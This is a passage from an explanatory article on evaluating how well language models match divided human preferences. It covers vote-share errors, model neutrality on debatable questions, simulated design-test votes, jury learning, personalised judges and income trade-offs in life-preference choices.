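The last model slightly favours the less popular answer, so majority agreement counts it as wrong. But it gives a much better idea of how divided people are than the first model does.

Measuring a vote share takes more people per item than finding the majority label. If 60% of all users would choose the same option and researchers ask five random users, the share they measure will be off by 17 percentage points on average, so even a model that correctly predicts 60% would seem to be off by that much. With 100 users, the average error is about 4 points.

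The model's probabilities can also be hard to get, as Groschupp and colleagues found with GPT-5. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question many times, or ask it to estimate the share of people who would say "deny". These two methods can give very different results, because a model might deny the request all 100 times and still correctly estimate that 60% of people would deny it.

### Why a perfect prediction doesn't settle the decision

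Suppose an assistant knows that 60% of users would deny the request. The phone still has to allow or deny it. If the assistant always denies it, it matches 60% of users. If it copies the split by denying at random 60% of the time, it matches only 52%, the rate at which two random users agree. To act well on even the best prediction of the vote, the assistant therefore needs a rule, such as following the majority, allowing a request only if more than 75% of people would, or asking the user whenever opinion is closely divided.

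An overall split can also hide large errors about particular groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that swaps the groups predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50–50 is exactly right, so its overall distance is 0, but its distance within each group is 0.6.

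### Models on questions that divide people

Radharapu and colleagues tested how five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, handle questions without a consensus. They used ten datasets covering seven kinds of disagreement, such as moral dilemmas and cultural norms. Where the datasets recorded votes, the researchers looked for questions whose most popular answer got no more than about 70% of them.

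When asked for its own view, with "debatable" as an option, GPT-4o chose "debatable" for 97% of the questions about personal taste. When asked instead to compare a short argument for each side, with a tie allowed, it declared a tie only 22% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from choosing "debatable" 85% of the time to declaring a tie 6% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 94% to under 1%.

Some of this drop may reflect the quality of the writing rather than the model's opinions. The arguments were up to 100 words long, and a model can prefer the better essay without favouring its conclusion. In another version of the test, GPT-4o scored each side separately. It gave both sides the same score on 19% of the taste questions when it read full arguments and on 92% when it read one-word answers, but it gave nearly all the one-word answers the lowest score. The models' neutrality also depended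 on the question format. On questions with conflicting evidence online, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when it could choose "debatable" and 31% of the time when the researchers didn't mention that option.

Neutrality is a crude substitute for matching vote shares, because "debatable" fits a 50–50 split and a 70–30 split equally well. For three kinds of question, Radharapu and colleagues compared the models with the human votes directly, by having each model judge every question three times and converting its verdicts into a split. The more consistently a model took one side, the further it was from the human split. This is partly due to the method, since a model that picks the same side three times gets a split of 100–0 even if that side is always the majority's.

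*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce the votes in real design tests. Companies often show people several versions of a screen, an illustration or a notification and ask which they prefer. The researchers collected 29 such tests, with 2,073 participants and 78 choices. They gave GPT-4.1 the same images and a description of the whole audience, and had it produce the answers of 20 participants at a time.

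The design that GPT-4.1's simulated participants chose most often was also the real participants' favourite in 53% of the choices. Guessing would have been right in roughly 40%, an estimate based on how many different designs the simulated participants chose. The simulated vote shares differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of the choices. With the newer GPT-5.2, the favourites matched in 65% of the choices and the vote shares differed significantly in 38%, but with only 78 choices, neither improvement was statistically significant.

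A non-significant difference doesn't mean that the shares matched. The tests had about 71 participants on average, too few to reliably distinguish a real 60–40 split from 50–50. The average distance is more informative. Kuric and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two splits with their average and also runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's average distance was 0.17. With two options, that is the distance between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, so an error of this size can easily put the wrong design ahead. Sampling noise explains some of this distance, but two groups of 71 people from the same evenly divided population would typically be only about 0.06 apart.

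The simulated votes were also too even. Their normalised entropy, which is 1 when every option gets the same number of votes, averaged 0.93, compared with 0.86 for real people's votes. With two options, these values correspond to splits of about 65–35 and 72–28. A designer who saw only the simulated votes would often think the choice mattered less than it did.

Simulating the participants one at a time, each with their own description, made the results much worse. Nearly all the simulated people gave the same answer. The vote shares now differed significantly in 91% of the choices, and the average distance rose to 0.45, about the same as between a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split. Simulated people who are plausible individually therefore don't necessarily form a realistic population.

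Kuric and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid using language models for opinions about designs. They are affiliated with UXtweak, the platform that hosted the tests, so they have some stake in that conclusion. GPT-5.2's 65% is more encouraging than they suggest, though a company relying on it would still choose a less popular design about a third of the time.

### Choosing whose votes count

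Vote shares normally give every participant equal weight, even if some have much more at stake. An evaluator can instead give those people's votes more weight. Suppose 5% of a weather app's users have been stalked, and 90% of them would deny the app their location, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 42.5% of users would deny the request, so the majority label is "allow". If people who have been stalked get half of the total weight, the share for "deny" rises to 65% and the label changes to "deny".

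In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a method for openly choosing whom a classifier should please. Some of them had also worked on disagreement deconvolution, and they took the fall in ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73 as a sign that no classifier can please everyone, so somebody has to make this choice.

They used 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity ratings from five people. The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, race and political affiliation. The method has four steps:

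1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score any comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
2. The evaluator fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying who should sit in them, for example six women and six men.
3. The system draws raters at random who fit the description, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the middle result as the verdict.

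The evaluator can also see how often juries of the same composition reached different verdicts. If 85 of 100 juries call a comment toxic, the verdict depends partly on which members of each group were drawn.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each compose a jury, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, these had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original data and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. These comments were more divisive than the rest, with two random raters disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

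The 14% probably overstates the effect of choosing different people, because the standard classifier was also a different model. It made larger errors than the jury model even when predicting the average rating of the original raters. A jury with the same composition as the original data might therefore also have changed some decisions. Comparing the moderators' juries with that jury would separate the effect of their choices from the effect of the new model.

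Evaluators choose juries by group, but most of the improvement in predicting ratings came from information about individuals. A standard model's predictions of single ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding each rater's identity reduced it to 0.61.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the ratings 2,614 people gave on five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Including each rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions somewhat, but including an identification number for each rater helped much more. Neither helped for people whose ratings the model had never seen. The demographic details had mainly helped with people who had a unique combination of them, which worked like an identification number.

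Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, had more success with groups. Their model uses the text and each rater's identity and demographic details to select which of several small networks make the prediction. On the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used, it beat jury learning and every other method tested in all demographic groups. But no method was best on all five datasets. On chatbot safety, where demographics hardly predicted the ratings, a more general language model did better.

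Given these results, a jury is most credible when its members have given plenty of answers themselves. It is much less credible when the evaluator knows only that a member is, for example, a woman over 60 and has a model guess the rest. Very specific groups also have few members, so the evaluator often has to choose between a precise description and a reliable estimate.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies *jury learning* as a method that gives annotators the authority to decide, rather than one that treats their labels as evidence of a correct answer. Accuracy can't show that an evaluator has given authority to the right people, so the evaluator has to defend that choice, just as a researcher who uses majority labels should defend counting everyone equally. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group, or use a jury to avoid blame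 for an unpopular decision. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries. They also point out that collecting details such as sexual orientation puts annotators' privacy at risk.

With more than two options, the evaluator must also choose a voting rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated juries of 30 and reports that the winning response could change with either the jury's composition or the voting rule. The group variant of AltRA-Test avoids both choices by checking a model against each group separately, but it doesn't produce a single decision.

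### Judging on behalf of one person

A developer who wants to serve one person needs to know that person's preferences, but doesn't need a jury. In *SenseJudge*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Li, Liu and colleagues built a judge that works from a small number of a person's past choices. Three annotators each compared the same 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses in eight categories, such as mathematics, writing and translation. The researchers used ten comparisons per category, or 80 per person, to learn each annotator's preferences.

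For each of these comparisons, a language model writes a short statement of why the person might have preferred the chosen response. The judge then repeats the comparisons with each statement in turn. The method tries different combinations of statements, taking a majority vote of the judge's decisions for each, and keeps the combination whose votes best match the person's choices. It uses that combination to judge new responses.

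Averaged over four language models, the personalised judges matched 70.66% of the annotators' choices. Without the statements, the same models applied one standard to everyone and matched 63.28%. The gain of 7.38 points is larger than the two to four points that the phone users' privacy statements added, perhaps because the statements used here came from actual choices about similar material. The personalised judges still missed about 29% of the choices, where guessing would miss half.

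It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from capturing individual preferences. A statement such as "prefers translations that keep the original tone" could help a judge predict almost anyone's choices. Taking the majority of several decisions may also make a judge more accurate, whatever the statements contain. Giving the judge one annotator's statements and scoring it against another's choices would test this directly. If the score hardly fell, the method would mainly have learned what people have in common. A study with only three annotators also can't show how many users would benefit, or whether some would be worse off, as some phone users were.

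### Which option, and at what price?

All the measures so far test which option a model chooses. A model can choose the option most people prefer even if it can't predict how much they care about it. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two tests. The weak test is whether a model can predict which option most people prefer, and the strong test is whether it can recover how much they would give up for that option.

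The researchers showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described things such as work, family and friends, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income, age at death and whether the person's work had been hard. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and had it either answer directly or reason first.

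GPT-5.4 did well on the weak test, identifying the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned. The researchers had to estimate these figures because they could not collect a reliable majority label for each of the 21,270 different pairs. The estimate uses four measurements: how often two people agreed (61%), how often one person repeated a choice four weeks later (74%), how often the model agreed with a person, and how often the model repeated itself. It assumes that people sometimes answer at random and otherwise choose what they prefer. Its standard error is about 12 points, so both figures are rough.

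The model agreed with individual people 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned. According to the same estimates, on average 71% of people's recorded answers were for the more popular life, so no model that gave everyone the same answer could have done much better.

For the strong test, the researchers divided each detail's effect on the choices by the effect of income. This gives the value of, for example, a longer life in terms of income. The published effects imply that GPT-5.4 valued longevity about 45% more than people did when it answered directly, and about 127% more when it reasoned. If people would give up $1,000 a year for a small increase in lifespan, the model would give up about $1,450 when answering directly and $2,270 when reasoning. It valued avoiding hard work about 31% less than people did when it answered directly, and about 75% more when it reasoned.

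Reasoning therefore seems to have made the model better at choosing the life most people prefer, but worse at estimating how much income they would give up for a longer life. Both can happen because many pairs don't test this trade-off closely. If one life is much longer and only slightly poorer, a model that greatly overvalues longevity will still choose the same life as most people. The error affects its choice when the extra years are few and the loss of income is large.

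Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that the model's direct answers were statistically consistent with people's valuations, but the margins of error were wide enough that a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. Telling the model about people's demographics and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results. The researchers don't claim that the model can recover a specific person's preferences.

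A similar test for phone permissions could offer users different benefits for sharing their location, such as saving five seconds or five minutes. An assistant might match the majority's decision in both cases and still be badly wrong about how much time saved would persuade users to share.

### What a fuller report could look like

Imagine a generic phone assistant and a test in which 100 users each decide on the same 100 requests. A report on the assistant could give four numbers:

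| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority agreement | 90% |
| Individual agreement | 73% |
| Agreement ceiling | 75% |
| Individual agreement for the worst-served tenth of users | 41% |

For a phone maker choosing default settings, the 90% may be the most useful number.

The individual agreement adds that the assistant differed from 2,700 of the 10,000 human decisions.

The ceiling shows that better predictions of the majority could prevent only 200 of those disagreements. The small gap also means the ten majorities the assistant missed were narrow, averaging 60–40.

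The disagreement is very unevenly distributed across users. The assistant matched the ten worst-served users on only 41% of their decisions, so always doing the opposite would have matched them on 59%. Luck can't explain the 41%, because the ten lowest scores would average about 65% if the assistant had the same 73% chance of matching every user.

Picking the users with the lowest scores exaggerates how badly the model serves them, because some of those scores are low partly by chance. The researcher can correct for this by using half of the requests to identify the worst-served users and the other half to calculate their agreement with the model. Reading those users' decisions may show what they have in common. If most of them refuse every location request, for example, a single extra setting could help them more than a better model would.
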